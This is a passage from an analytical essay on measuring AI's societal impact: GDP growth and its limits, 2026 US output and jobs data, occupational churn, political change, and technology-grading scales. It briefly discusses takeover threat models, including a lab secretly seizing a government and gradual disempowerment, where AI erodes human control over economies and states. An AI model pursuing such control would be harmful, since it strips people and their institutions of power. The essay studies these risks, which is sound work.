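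He accepts the stock market value of leading AI projects as a better indicator than output. It would react sooner, since investors pay for profits they expect. But it would fall whenever investors became nervous, even if AI kept improving.

Kokotajlo's objection is decisive against using output as an alarm, but much weaker against using it to measure how widely AI has spread. A single laboratory could take control of a government in secret, but if the world economy grew by 19% a year, billions of people would almost certainly notice changes in what they were buying.

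### Cheap goods and new goods

To add up haircuts, cars and software, statisticians need prices, and AI could change prices enormously. When they calculate the growth of real output, which excludes inflation, they weight each good by its share of spending:

growth of real output = sum over all goods of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

Suppose the amount of artificial light people buy doubles every year, while the amount of everything else they buy grows by 1%. As light gets cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on it.

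| Share of spending that goes to light | Growth of real output |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10.9% |
| 1% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% |

Light is as impressive a technology in the last row as in the first, but by the last row it contributes almost nothing to the growth rate. This happens only if spending on a good falls as the good becomes cheaper. If people found so many uses for cheap light that they spent more on it, its weight in the growth rate would rise.

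The US Bureau of Economic Analysis once avoided changing weights by using the prices of one fixed year. In the 1990s it switched to chain-weighting, which in effect makes every year a base year. A comment under *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* quotes the bureau's explanation that computer prices had fallen so fast that the growth rate depended heavily on which fixed year it chose.

In his 2021 essay, John Wentworth concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the smoothness of real GDP about whether AI takeoff would be smooth. After a huge jump in AI, the goods that AI had made cheap would have little weight in GDP, and whatever it couldn't make cheaper would dominate. Paintings by the old masters are an extreme example of the latter. Wentworth is right that steady past growth is weak evidence against an abrupt takeoff, but it doesn't follow that growth would stay smooth during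 one. In the first row of the table, light adds ten percentage points to growth before its share shrinks.

New goods cause a separate problem, because price statistics can miss what people save by switching to them. In the 1990s the economist William Nordhaus compared official price statistics with the price of light itself, whether it came from a candle, a gas lamp or an electric bulb. The official statistics followed the prices of particular lamps and fuels, so they missed most of the saving from each switch. Nordhaus found that they had overstated the rise in the price of light since 1800 by a factor of about a thousand. Free products, such as many websites and chatbots, are the extreme case because they have no price to record.

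Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, regards the difficulty of valuing new products as a measurement problem that good surveys could solve, by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a product. The harder problem is that, even with perfect data, GDP growth can fall when a new product makes people better off. Suppose an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5% a year. Then the string quartet is invented, and the number of performances grows by only 1% a year. As food becomes plentiful, people spend a growing share of their income on music. GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%, although everyone has as much food as before and music as well.

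In a more extreme version, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, but people always move their spending to newer goods that are still scarce. Growth then stays constant forever. Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but this adds nothing to output because readers spend their money on new books.

In the past, output has measured how well off people are well enough. People in countries with higher output per person are nearly always better off, and so are people in later centuries than in earlier ones. Trammell claims that this pattern doesn't help much in comparing possible futures. AI that invented many new kinds of goods could leave people better off than AI that only produced more of the old ones, and still produce slower output growth.

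Measuring output at fixed prices would not solve this either. If an inventor turned the oceans into orange juice, output measured at the old price of juice would rise enormously, even though the main change would be a lot of free juice.

### Forecasts of growth

Forecasts of AI's effect on output differ too widely for the choice of index to explain much of the gap. In the 80,000 Hours interview with Ajeya Cotra, host Rob Wiblin said thoughtful people's estimates of the peak effect range from an extra 0.3 percentage points of annual growth to annual growth of 1,000% or more. Adding 0.3 points to the usual 2% in rich countries would shorten output's doubling time from 35 years to about 30. At 1,000% a year, output would double every three and a half months.

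Cotra thinks people who expect little change rely on the steady 2% growth of the last 150 years, while people who expect explosive growth rely on the acceleration over the last 10,000. The second group attributes the acceleration to a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, those ideas produced more food, and the food supported more people. If AI and robots could do all the work needed to build more AI and robots, a similar loop could start again and run much faster.

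Each side also has an explanation for the other's mistake. Those who expect slow growth point out that people have predicted an economic revolution from almost every major technology. Those who expect fast growth reply that sceptics assume there will always be bottlenecks, but that the specific ones they name would only keep growth below 1,000%, not hold it to 2% or even 10%. Cotra leans towards expecting fast growth.

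O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, plot five published scenarios for world output per person up to 2050. The lower ones add a few percent over a decade, the higher ones show explosive growth, and one ends in human extinction. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the spread largely to AI researchers expecting AGI when most economists don't. The low estimates also cover only the abilities of models that already existed, such as GPT-4 from 2023, so a low and a high forecast may not contradict each other, because they can assume different AI abilities. The extinction scenario is hard to classify under Christiano's definition, because if everyone died before growth sped up, output would never double in either four years or one.

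Trammell's forecast covers an unusually wide range. In the simplest model of full automation, robots produce everything, including more robots, and growth equals the share of output that goes into new robots multiplied by the number of robots one robot can build in a year. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, so Trammell doesn't think biology or physics rules out extremely fast growth. But he gives about a 1 in 3 chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or human contact, will keep growth from ever rising more than tenfold.

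If everything is automated and no such limit applies, the middle 50% of Trammell's forecast for peak growth runs from ten times to a trillion times today's rate. His median across both cases is ten times today's rate, or around 30% a year. At that rate, output would double in under three years but never within one year, so Christiano's test would not give a result.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model in which users can try out such assumptions. It has three parts. In the first, investment pays for chips, data centres and better algorithms. The second uses the resulting computing power to calculate what share of work tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available to do them. In the third, people, AI and equipment produce output, part of which is reinvested in AI. This reinvestment creates the feedback loop behind predictions of explosive growth, but the model also includes factors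 that slow growth, such as the cost of building factories quickly and tasks that AI can't yet do.

Users of *GATE* can change how well AI substitutes for people and how much computing power full automation requires. In the standard version, an imaginary planner who knows the future chooses investment levels to maximize the value of total consumption over time. An optional setting accounts for real investors' uncertainty about the future.

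*GATE* has a simple account of what people want to buy, which leaves out, among other things, how people change what they buy as they get richer. That change is how string quartets slowed growth in Trammell's example, so the model can't show whether the same would happen after full automation. Its explosive scenarios are better evidence about how much an automated economy could produce than about the growth rate statisticians would publish.

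### American output in 2026

So far the data are close to the bottom of the range. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that data centre construction had raised American GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. This is the total effect on the level of output since mid-2024, not an addition to growth every year. The estimate rises to about 0.6% when it includes extra spending by people made richer by the accompanying rise in share prices.

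Spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. But about 1 percentage point of that went to imported equipment, which doesn't count towards American output. The extra demand also pushed up interest rates, which held back housing and other investment. Furman modelled these effects with the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy. He notes in *What If?* that this model tends to show small responses to changes.

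Furman's calculation from a year earlier suggested a much larger effect. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports his finding that American growth in early 2025 would have been only 0.1% a year without investment in data centres and information technology. He subtracted one category of spending to get this figure. The 2026 estimate is the better guide to AI's effect because it compares the actual economy with a simulated one in which the boom never happened, and so allows for imports and for what people would otherwise have done with the money.

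Christiano's definition, however, uses world output, which includes a chip made in Taiwan wherever it is sold. An American figure that excludes imports therefore leaves out part of what the data centre boom has added to world output.

More importantly, Furman's 0.3% measures the building of equipment for AI and leaves out anything people produce with it. He sees only small and debatable signs of higher productivity. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, also finds that AI's effect on productivity appears small. American productivity has been growing faster in recent years, but most of the change came before generative AI had spread.

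The faster growth may not come from technology. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a productivity measure that removes the effect of using existing workers and machines more intensively. That measure grew by 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since output per hour also rises when workers get more equipment. Still, the 0.07% figure should be higher if AI were already making the whole economy much more efficient.

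These data fit badly with the idea that output would follow AI research closely. METR estimated that Anthropic's research was moving twice as fast by October 2026, while the effect on national productivity was still hard to find. This could be the early part of one of the smooth curves in the table, with AI growing rapidly from a tiny base, or it could equally be a technology that never grows large enough to double output. A few years of output data can't distinguish the two, because they would look the same until late.

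### Output as an impact measure

Economic output is a measure of impact. It rises when people use an invention, even an old one, and an invention that nobody uses adds little more than the cost of the research. Output can therefore differ greatly from a count of discoveries. OpenAI's mathematics release added hundreds of solved problems to the count in one day, but if each of the model's roughly 4,000 attempts cost between $100 and $1,000, the whole effort cost at most about $4 million, or around a hundred-thousandth of one percent of American GDP.

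Output has an advantage over a list of social changes as a measure of impact, because it gives more weight to whatever people spend more on. Trammell suggests that spending may be a reasonable stand-in for attention, so real growth might be a fair index of how fast the world seems to people to be changing. But people don't pay for everything that changes their lives. For example, a free chatbot can take up hours of someone's day without adding anything directly to consumer spending.

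Investment can also raise output before people's lives change much. Building a data centre, for example, adds to output before the centre opens. Output doesn't depend on who receives it either. Growth of 20% in a year from AI could mean that every household has a fifth more to spend, or that a few companies collect the entire gain while millions of people lose their jobs.

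## Measuring change in work, cities, institutions and politics

An economy can grow by 20% in a year while most people keep the same jobs, homes and rights. Researchers studying how far a society has changed therefore also look at what people do for a living, where they live and who governs them. These have no common unit like money, so each needs its own measure, and one measure can show large changes in a decade when another shows small ones.

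### Why societies change later than their machines

In 1922 William Ogburn, the sociologist who counted duplicate inventions, also published a theory of the gap between technical and social change. He divided culture into a material part, such as factories, machines and raw materials, and an adaptive part, the customs, laws and organisations through which people live with the material things. He argued that in modern times the material part usually changes first and the adaptive part follows after a delay, which he called cultural lag. During the lag, people live by rules that suited the old conditions.

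Ogburn's most detailed example is compensation for accidents at work. Under American common law, injured workers had to sue their employer, who could avoid liability by arguing that the worker had accepted the risk or been careless, or that a fellow employee had caused the injury. Ogburn estimated that by 1850–70 railways, mines and factories had made accidents common enough to need a different system. The states did not have satisfactory compensation laws until about 1915, so he put the lag at about half a century.

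The start and end dates of the lag are both open to argument. The start date is when the country should have acted, which depends on how many uncompensated injuries one is prepared to accept. The end date depends on which law counts as acting. If the lag ended when Alabama weakened one of the employers' defences in 1885, it lasted 15 to 35 years.

In *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms*, the economist Carlota Perez (2009) gives institutions a larger role. She counts five technological revolutions, from Richard Arkwright's cotton mill in 1771 to Intel's microprocessor in 1971. Each one spreads a new idea of how to run an organisation well. In the 1960s, for example, a government ministry had much the same manuals and layers of management as a large manufacturer. Companies learn the new way first, because competitors drive out those that don't. Most public bodies face no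 such pressure, and Perez finds they have typically lagged by 20 to 30 years.

Ogburn thought that laws and customs catch up with a technology after it arrives. Perez thinks a technology can't produce most of its wealth until society rebuilds its institutions to fit it, and that institutions that fitted the last technological revolution too well obstruct the next one. If Perez is right, slow institutions would also delay AI's economic effects.

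Neither theory measures how fast a society is changing overall. In *What Is Social Acceleration?*, the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa first separates technical acceleration, in which people deliberately make travel, communication or production faster, from the acceleration of social change. Processors can get faster every year without changing how anyone lives, and if political parties rewrote their programmes every two years instead of every four, social change would speed up without any new technology.

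Rosa defines the present as the period during which past experience remains a good guide to what to expect. Social change accelerates when that period gets shorter. A single upheaval, such as a new way of organising factory work, is therefore social change but not acceleration, unless upheavals are coming at shorter intervals.

He doesn't attach a number to this, but one could look like the following. Suppose half of what people know about their trade at 25 is out of date after *h* years. The share that still holds at 65 is then

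2<sup>−40/*h*</sup>

If *h* is 40 years, half of it still holds; if *h* is 20, a quarter does; and if *h* is 10, about 6% does. In *Terrorists and High-Speed Surfers*, Rosa (2011) claims that change used to keep pace with the generations and now happens within a single one, which would put *h* well below 40. Nobody has collected the data to check this, and Rosa points out that sociologists have no agreed definition of the rate of social change.

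### Occupations

Work has the best long-run data, because censuses have asked people about their occupation since the nineteenth century. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, sort American jobs into 20 groups. They then add up how much each group's share of employment changed over a decade, ignoring whether it rose or fell:

churn = sum over all groups of |share at the end − share at the start|

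Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales jobs fell from 10.8% of employment to 9.1%, which adds 1.7 percentage points to churn. Business jobs rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, which adds 1.4. Churn counts every shift twice, because one group's loss is another's gain, so churn of 20 points means that 10% of employment has moved between groups.

Churn was highest between 1940 and 1970, when farming's share of jobs fell by more than 13 percentage points, cars took over from railways and office work grew quickly. It was lower in the computer age, and the years from 1990 to 2017 were the most stable since 1880.

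Robert Atkinson and John Wu reach a similar conclusion in ITIF's *False Alarmism* (2017), which goes back to 1850. For each occupation, they take the number of jobs at the end of a decade and subtract the number it would have had if it had grown as fast as total employment. They add up the absolute differences and divide by total jobs at the start of the decade. They do this with two lists of occupations, one drawn up in 1950 and a more detailed one from 2010.

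| Period | Churn, 1950 list | Churn, 2010 list |
|---|---|---|
| 1850s | 60% | – |
| 1960s | Over 25% | 46% |
| 2000s | 14% | 18% |
| 2010–15 | 6% | 10% |

This calculation equals the formula above multiplied by 1 + *g*, where *g* is the growth of total employment over the decade, so the same reshuffling of jobs scores higher in a fast-growing country. The American labour force grew by more than 40% a decade in the nineteenth century. Dividing 60% by 1.4 to correct for this gives about 43%, which makes the 1850s perhaps three times as turbulent as the 2000s, rather than four.

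The last row covers only five years, and whether it shows churn still falling depends on the list. Churn was on course for about 20% in the decade on the 2010 list, slightly more than in the 2000s, and about 12% on the 1950 list, slightly less than in the 2000s.

Deming and colleagues found more occupational churn between 2010 and 2022 than in any period since the 1970s, although the years up to 2019 had been among the quietest on record. Covid is an obvious cause. The period is also 12 years long, while most of the others are ten, so employment shares had more time to change. Some of the change seems to come from technology, especially online shopping. Retail sales jobs fell from 7.5% of employment in 2013 to 5.7% in 2023, a decline that began long before ChatGPT.

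Churn misses any change in work that doesn't change job titles. A secretary who typed letters in 1990 and one who supervises an AI system today have the same occupation. But an employer who starts calling office supervisors managers creates churn without changing anyone's work. Occupations can also take a long time to disappear. Otis developed self-service lifts in the 1920s, but the number of American lift operators kept rising until it reached about 114,000 in 1950, then took another 40 years to fall to almost zero.

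### Cities

Urban share, the fraction of the population living in towns, depends heavily on what counts as a town. In England and Wales around 1850, it was about 54% counting towns of at least 2,500 people, and about 41% counting only those of at least 10,000.

The historian Ian Morris uses the size of the largest city instead, because it is possible to estimate this even for societies that never held a census. He treats it as a sign of how well a society can organise itself, since a million people in one place need food, water and some kind of order every day. In his index of social development, Tokyo, the largest city in 2000 with 26.7 million people, scores 250 points. Other cities score in proportion:

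points = population / 106,800

New York in 2000 scores 156 points, London in 1900 about 62, London in 1800 about 8 and ancient Rome about 9. By this measure, the West was slightly less organised at the start of the nineteenth century than under the emperor Augustus. The scale also adds 9.4 points for every extra million people, whether they turn a village into a city the size of ancient Rome or make Tokyo 4% larger.

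Morris's index has four parts, each worth up to 250 points: city size, energy use per person, information technology and the capacity to make war. The last three depend directly on technology, so a rise in the total doesn't necessarily mean that people have reorganised how they live.

Cities are unlikely to give early signs of an AI takeoff. Most people in rich countries already live in towns, and a large data centre can use as much electricity as a city while adding hardly any residents.

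### Laws, agencies, parties and votes

Political change leaves plenty of records, but every way of counting them leaves something out.

| Instrument | Calculation | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| New laws | Laws passed on a subject each year | A landmark law counts the same as a minor amendment |
| New agencies | Number of agencies, or their staff and budgets | A new agency may be an old one with a new name |
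| Party conflict | Share of votes in parliament in which most of one party opposes most of the other | It misses disputes that divide every party internally |
| Franchise | Share of adults who have the right to vote | It can't rise above 100%, and doesn't show what voters can achieve |

The repeal of Britain's Corn Laws shows how measures of party conflict can mislead. The laws kept grain expensive by taxing imports, and the Conservative prime minister Robert Peel repealed them in 1846 with the opposition's support. About two thirds of the Conservatives who voted were against him. The vote split the governing party for a generation, but in statistics on party conflict it would look like an ordinary clash between two parties.

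Frequent change can also leave important things unchanged. Rosa calls this "frenetic standstill", according to Bart Zantvoort on a blog about the history of ideas. If a parliament amended its tax law fifty times a year without altering who pays, the count of new laws would be very high, but little would have changed.

### Britain from 1760 to 1850

Two of the revolutions on Perez's list began in Britain in this period, one with Arkwright's mill in 1771 and the other with the trial of the *Rocket* steam locomotive in 1829. The figures below are rounded. The output figures come from estimates by Stephen Broadberry and other economic historians, and the town figures come from the historian Jan de Vries.

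| Measure | What happened | Fast or slow? |
|---|---|---|
| English patents | About 200 in the 1760s, about 4,600 in the 1840s | Fast: doubled about every 18 years |
| Output per head | Rose by about three quarters from 1750 to 1850 | Slow: about 0.6% a year |
| Share of people in towns of at least 10,000, England and Wales | 17% in 1750, 20% in 1800, 41% in 1850 | Slow until 1800, then fast |
| Population of London | 0.96 million in 1801, 2.36 million in 1851 | Fairly fast: doubled in about 40 years |
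| Right to vote, England and Wales | No general reform until 1832, when the number of voters rose by about half | Slow, apart from one jump |

Only patents show rapid change over the whole period. They probably understate it, because a patent cost more than £100, more than most workers earned in a year. When Parliament cut the fees in 1852, patents rose from around 500 a year to more than 2,000.

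Output per head grew so slowly that it would have taken more than a century to double. But the population nearly tripled, so total output rose more than fourfold. It was new for population and output per head to rise together like this, since rapid population growth had usually made people poorer in earlier centuries.

London was a poor measure of urban change because it grew only a little faster than the country as a whole, while the industrial towns of the north grew much faster. By 1831 Manchester had well over 100,000 people but no member of parliament of its own, while Old Sarum had two members and almost no residents. The Reform Act of 1832 corrected this imbalance, but still left about four in five men and all women without a vote.

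Ogburn's method gives a different impression of British politics. Parliament first sent paid inspectors into textile factories under an act of 1833, 62 years after Arkwright's mill opened. It set up a railway inspectorate in 1840, only 11 years after the *Rocket*'s trial. Judging by these two cases, Parliament was learning to respond to new technology much sooner. Part of the reason may be that railways also endangered politicians. Factory machines mostly injured workers and their children, whereas a train killed the politician William Huskisson on the day the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened.

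### Jobs and politics in 2026

Occupational churn can't yet show what generative AI has done to work. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the first full decade of data will end in 2032. Researchers have looked instead at young people, because employers can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone.

Studies of AI's effect on employment have had mixed findings. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

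The two French results are compatible. If a tenth of a company's staff leave each year and it replaces only half of them, hiring falls by 50% immediately, but headcount falls by 5% in the first year. The Canadian result is a more serious challenge, because it suggests that something other than AI may be keeping young people out of work. Comparing young workers with their peers, as the American study does, controls for causes that affect everyone, but not for those that mainly affect exposed occupations, such as the end of a hiring boom in software.

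Even a large effect on young people might never appear in churn. For example, if employers hire experienced programmers instead of beginners, programming keeps the same share of jobs.

In politics, the most visible response has been local. CNBC counted 41 ballot measures on data centres in ten American states on 3 November 2026. Voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them, and the news site Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. But 41 is a small number for a country with nearly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships. Such measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so they are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere.

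The amount of change measured in Congress depends on whether one counts proposals or laws. By 4 December, according to the AI policy publication Transformer, members had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none had become law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would apply from the middle of 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can fully automate AI research to arrive before then, during 2027.

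Most of these political events are reactions to AI rather than results of people using it. One test is whether the same thing would have happened if companies had built the technology and nobody had used it. Opponents of data centres complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and would do so even if the computers inside did nothing useful. The bills in Congress are largely about what AI might do in future.

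Hiring is harder to classify. An employer may take on fewer graduates because AI already does their work, or because it might do so by the time they are trained. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls the second case anticipatory disinvestment, in which companies and workers stop investing in a skill before machines can replace it, making the replacement more likely.

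Reactions to a technology are also social change, and they can slow a takeoff. But an index that combined them with the effects of use could rise by the same amount whether people feared AI or had come to depend on it.

### Small steps in AI, large changes in institutions

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control of their societies even if AI never improves abruptly and no AI system tries to seize power. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they couldn't function without human participation. About 60% of American GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of GDP, so companies need people both as workers and as customers. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given even undemocratic rulers a reason to educate people and grant them some rights. Ideas and customs have depended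 on people to pass them on, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out.

People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think the systems' dependence on people may matter more than deliberate steering, and that this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

AI could remove this dependence gradually. Each small improvement gives companies and governments a reason to give it a few more tasks, and those that refuse fall behind their rivals. A state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less need to listen to its citizens. The companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for voters to reverse the process.

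Most of the usual measures would give little warning. Output could grow quickly, and people could become richer through investments or government payments while their share of economic power shrank. Wages might even rise at first, as they do in a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, before collapsing while there are still tasks AI hasn't taken over. The share of adults with the right to vote would stay at 100%. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, some of whose cultures are in certain ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence within modern states.

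Labour's share of income would be a better indicator. If it fell by two percentage points a year, no single year's change would look dramatic, but the share would go from 60% to zero in 30 years. Another indicator is the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on wages.

Countries that depend on oil revenue provide some support for the claim that states treat people well because they need them. Many of their governments raise little tax from citizens and allow them few political rights. Norway is an exception, but it was already a democracy when it found oil. This suggests that strong institutions might survive full automation if they are in place beforehand, although Norway still needs its citizens' work and a fully automated state would not.

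*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This is a weakness, because mass unemployment could shrink the market for AI products, unrest could disrupt the supply of chips, and frightened voters could elect governments that restrict AI while they still can. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance, but they think economic, political and cultural pressures would together wear it down. We can't settle this from history, because no society has ever replaced most of its workers.

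### Causes, and whose lives count

Measuring a social change is much easier than showing that a technology caused it. ITIF tried to identify the causes of changes in occupations by judging each rise and fall individually. It attributed the 7,000 car repair jobs that appeared in the 1910s to technology, but it attributed the occupation's growth in the middle of the century to higher incomes and the move to the suburbs, although people could hardly have moved there without cars. It also attributed half of the manufacturing jobs lost in the 2000s to foreign trade. These choices imply that technology created about six jobs for every ten it eliminated between 2010 and 2015, but other reasonable choices would give a different ratio.

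Political causes can be even harder to separate. Some of the upheaval in American farm work in the 1860s came from the end of slavery. In Britain, William Pitt proposed reforming Parliament in 1785, when few factories used steam, and fear of the French Revolution then helped delay reform for decades. The growth of industrial towns made the old system harder to defend, but it doesn't explain why change came in 1832. Comparing similar firms or places, as Damron did for North Carolina manufacturers with and without electricity, gives better evidence of cause than national totals do.

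The result also depends on whose life we look at. The 2015 blog essay *You Call this Progress?* imagines one person who sleeps from 1885 to 1950 and another who sleeps from 1950 to 2015. The first wakes up to cars, aircraft, radio, television and atomic bombs. The second recognises most of what they see, and can understand a mobile phone as a kind of telephone. The essay concludes that daily life changed more in the earlier period.

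That is plausible for someone who mainly notices machines. The essay treats growing tolerance of different races and sexual orientations separately, as an area that changed substantially after 1970. A Black sleeper from Mississippi, or a woman who wanted a bank loan in her own name, might well find 2015 stranger than someone from 1885 would have found 1950. How much has changed also depends on where people live. One commenter on the essay suggested that the main change since the 1930s and 1940s was that things like fridges and cars, once only for the very rich, had become everyday items. Another replied that this was an American perspective, since most of the world's people still have few of them.

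National averages hide such differences too. Britain had about 240,000 handloom weavers in the cotton industry around 1820 and about 40,000 in 1850. Their share of British workers fell from roughly 4% to less than 0.5%, which would have added only about one point of churn per decade. But a man who learned to weave in 1810 saw most of what he knew about earning a living become worthless. By Rosa's definition, social change was very fast for him and may have been slow for a farm labourer elsewhere.

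Unpaid work is missing from the figures. As vacuum cleaners and washing machines spread, many American families stopped employing servants and cleaned their own homes. Churn includes the jobs the servants lost but not the hours of housework that family members, mostly women, took on.

### Institutions that hold and then break

A yearly count of parliamentary reforms in Britain would have stayed close to zero from 1760 until just before 1832. Meanwhile, more and more people moved to towns with no member of parliament. The population of these towns would have been a better measure than the number of reforms, because it shows how badly an institution fits the society around it. Ogburn looked for the same kind of mismatch in accident law.

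The mismatch can be dangerous as well as unfair. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which small disruptions weaken a society's resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. Anyone who measured only visible change would see very little until that event.

A mismatch caused by AI could be easy to miss. Suppose the law requires an official to decide every claim for disability benefits. The official used to spend an hour on each claim, but now AI drafts the decisions and the official approves each one in ten seconds. The law, the agency and the official's job title have not changed, so none of the instruments in the table would detect a difference, but measuring the time spent on each claim would.

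Measuring the mismatch still wouldn't show when an institution will change. Britain's electoral map was already badly out of date when Pitt's reform failed in 1785, but it lasted another 47 years.

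## Ranking technologies by their effect on society

Since changes in jobs, towns and politics can't be added up, some writers instead judge each technology's overall effect on society and give it a grade. Grading combines counting with measuring impact, because one can count how many technologies reach each grade in a given time.

The best-known scale comes from the American statistician Nate Silver, whose 2024 book *On the Edge* borrows the idea from the Richter scale for earthquakes. Silver's Technological Richter Scale has ten levels, which Mowshowitz quotes and discusses in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. At level 1, an idea is a half-formed thought in the shower. It reaches level 2 when someone tries it out, level 3 when it enters an official record such as a patent, and level 4 when somebody pays for it. A level 5 invention is important in its category, like the leading brand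 of windscreen wipers. The higher levels affect society more widely:

- Level 6: a candidate for technology of the year. Post-it notes are a 6.0 and video recorders about a 6.8 or 6.9.
- Level 7: a leading invention of its decade, with a measurable effect on everyday life. Credit cards are near the bottom of this level and social media near the top.
- Level 8: a candidate for technology of the century, such as cars, electricity or the internet.
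- Level 9: one of the most important inventions of all time. Silver's examples are fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press and nuclear weapons.
- Level 10: a technology that begins a new epoch for the whole planet. AI would qualify if it took over humanity's dominant position.

Silver takes two rules from earthquakes. Each level is ten times as powerful as the one below it, and about ten times as rare.

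### What the two rules imply

Suppose that one level 8 technology arrives per century, and let its impact be the unit. The rules then give these figures for a period of 1,000 years:

| Level | Number of technologies | Impact of each | Total impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 7 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 8 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |

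Every level contributes the same total impact, but 90% of the technologies are at level 5. Only about one in a thousand is at level 8 or above, yet these provide half of the total impact. An unweighted count would therefore consist mostly of things like windscreen wipers, and including levels 1 to 4 would make this worse.

Weighting by impact also makes it matter less where one technology ends and the next begins. Splitting electricity into ten level 7 technologies, such as lighting and motors, lengthens the list but doesn't change the total impact.

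If technologies of every level arrived ten times as fast, as in a "century in a decade", a technology of the century would arrive every decade, one of the decade every year, and one of the year about every five weeks. The numbers at each level would be the same if inventors produced no more than before but each invention mattered ten times as much. Each invention would then move up one level, so the hundred 7s in the table would become 8s. Someone looking only at the higher levels couldn't tell whether inventions had become more frequent or more powerful.

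The most important technologies are also too rare to reveal an acceleration quickly. Even if level 8 technologies came once a decade on average, at random times, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in a given decade. At level 6, the number per decade would jump from 10 to 100, which would be hard to miss, but counting at that level means including things like Post-it notes again.

The totals are equal only because both of Silver's factors are ten. A magnitude 7 earthquake produces ten times as much ground movement as a magnitude 6 earthquake, but releases about 32 times as much energy. If the impact of technologies rose as steeply as earthquake energy, level 9 would contribute a hundred times as much as level 5.

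Silver's examples don't fit the second rule very well either. Public electricity supply dates from 1882, the car from 1885 and the internet from 1983, which makes three technologies of the century in 101 years. At level 3, where patents start, the rule allows about 1,000 inventions a year, but the United States alone granted an average of more than 50,000 patents a year between 1840 and 2010. The surplus at level 8 could mean that major inventions have become more frequent, or that people overrate recent ones, as they may when listing milestones.

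The names of the levels can completely hide an acceleration. If graders always award level 8 to the best invention of the century, every century will have a level 8 technology, regardless of how much changes. To notice a change of pace, graders have to compare new technologies with fixed examples such as electricity.

### Three grades without numbers

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) grades technologies by the kind of change they could cause. All three grades require change that is irreversible in practice, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Electricity meets this test because hospitals and trade now depend on it, and getting rid of it would probably kill a great many people. The grades differ in how many areas of life the change affects and how extreme it is.

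| Grade | Kind of irreversible change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly in one area, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | In most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Also extreme enough to change measures of human progress and well-being radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

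Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give nuclear weapons the lowest of these grades, below electricity, because they consider how much of life the weapons have changed. Silver puts them a level above electricity because he considers the chance that they could destroy humanity. A single number can't show that a technology has an extreme effect on a few areas of life and little on the rest.

The word "transformative" is also misleading here, because transformative AI in the usual sense belongs in the top grade of this scheme. To reach the middle grade, AI would only have to match electricity's effect on society.

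No single technology clearly deserves the top grade. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think the two revolutions came from clusters of technologies, perhaps together with other changes in society. They suggest that AI could still reach this grade because it is more like a cluster, including language processing, computer vision and robot learning.

They grade a technology by its potential, so AI could receive a grade before many people use it. They thought the AI of the time could already be narrowly transformative if governments used it more widely for surveillance. They don't assume that AI will pass through the grades in order, and think radical change could come without smaller changes first as a warning. They leave open how long any of this would take, though they think AI could match electricity's impact in much less time because so much information technology is already in place.

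*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) instead defines transformative AI by a numerical threshold, as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing people in at least half of all economically useful work. This is easier to check than a grade, but it covers only effects on work. AI that a government used to make a dictatorship permanent would not qualify if nearly everyone kept their job.

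### The LEAP panel's grades for AI

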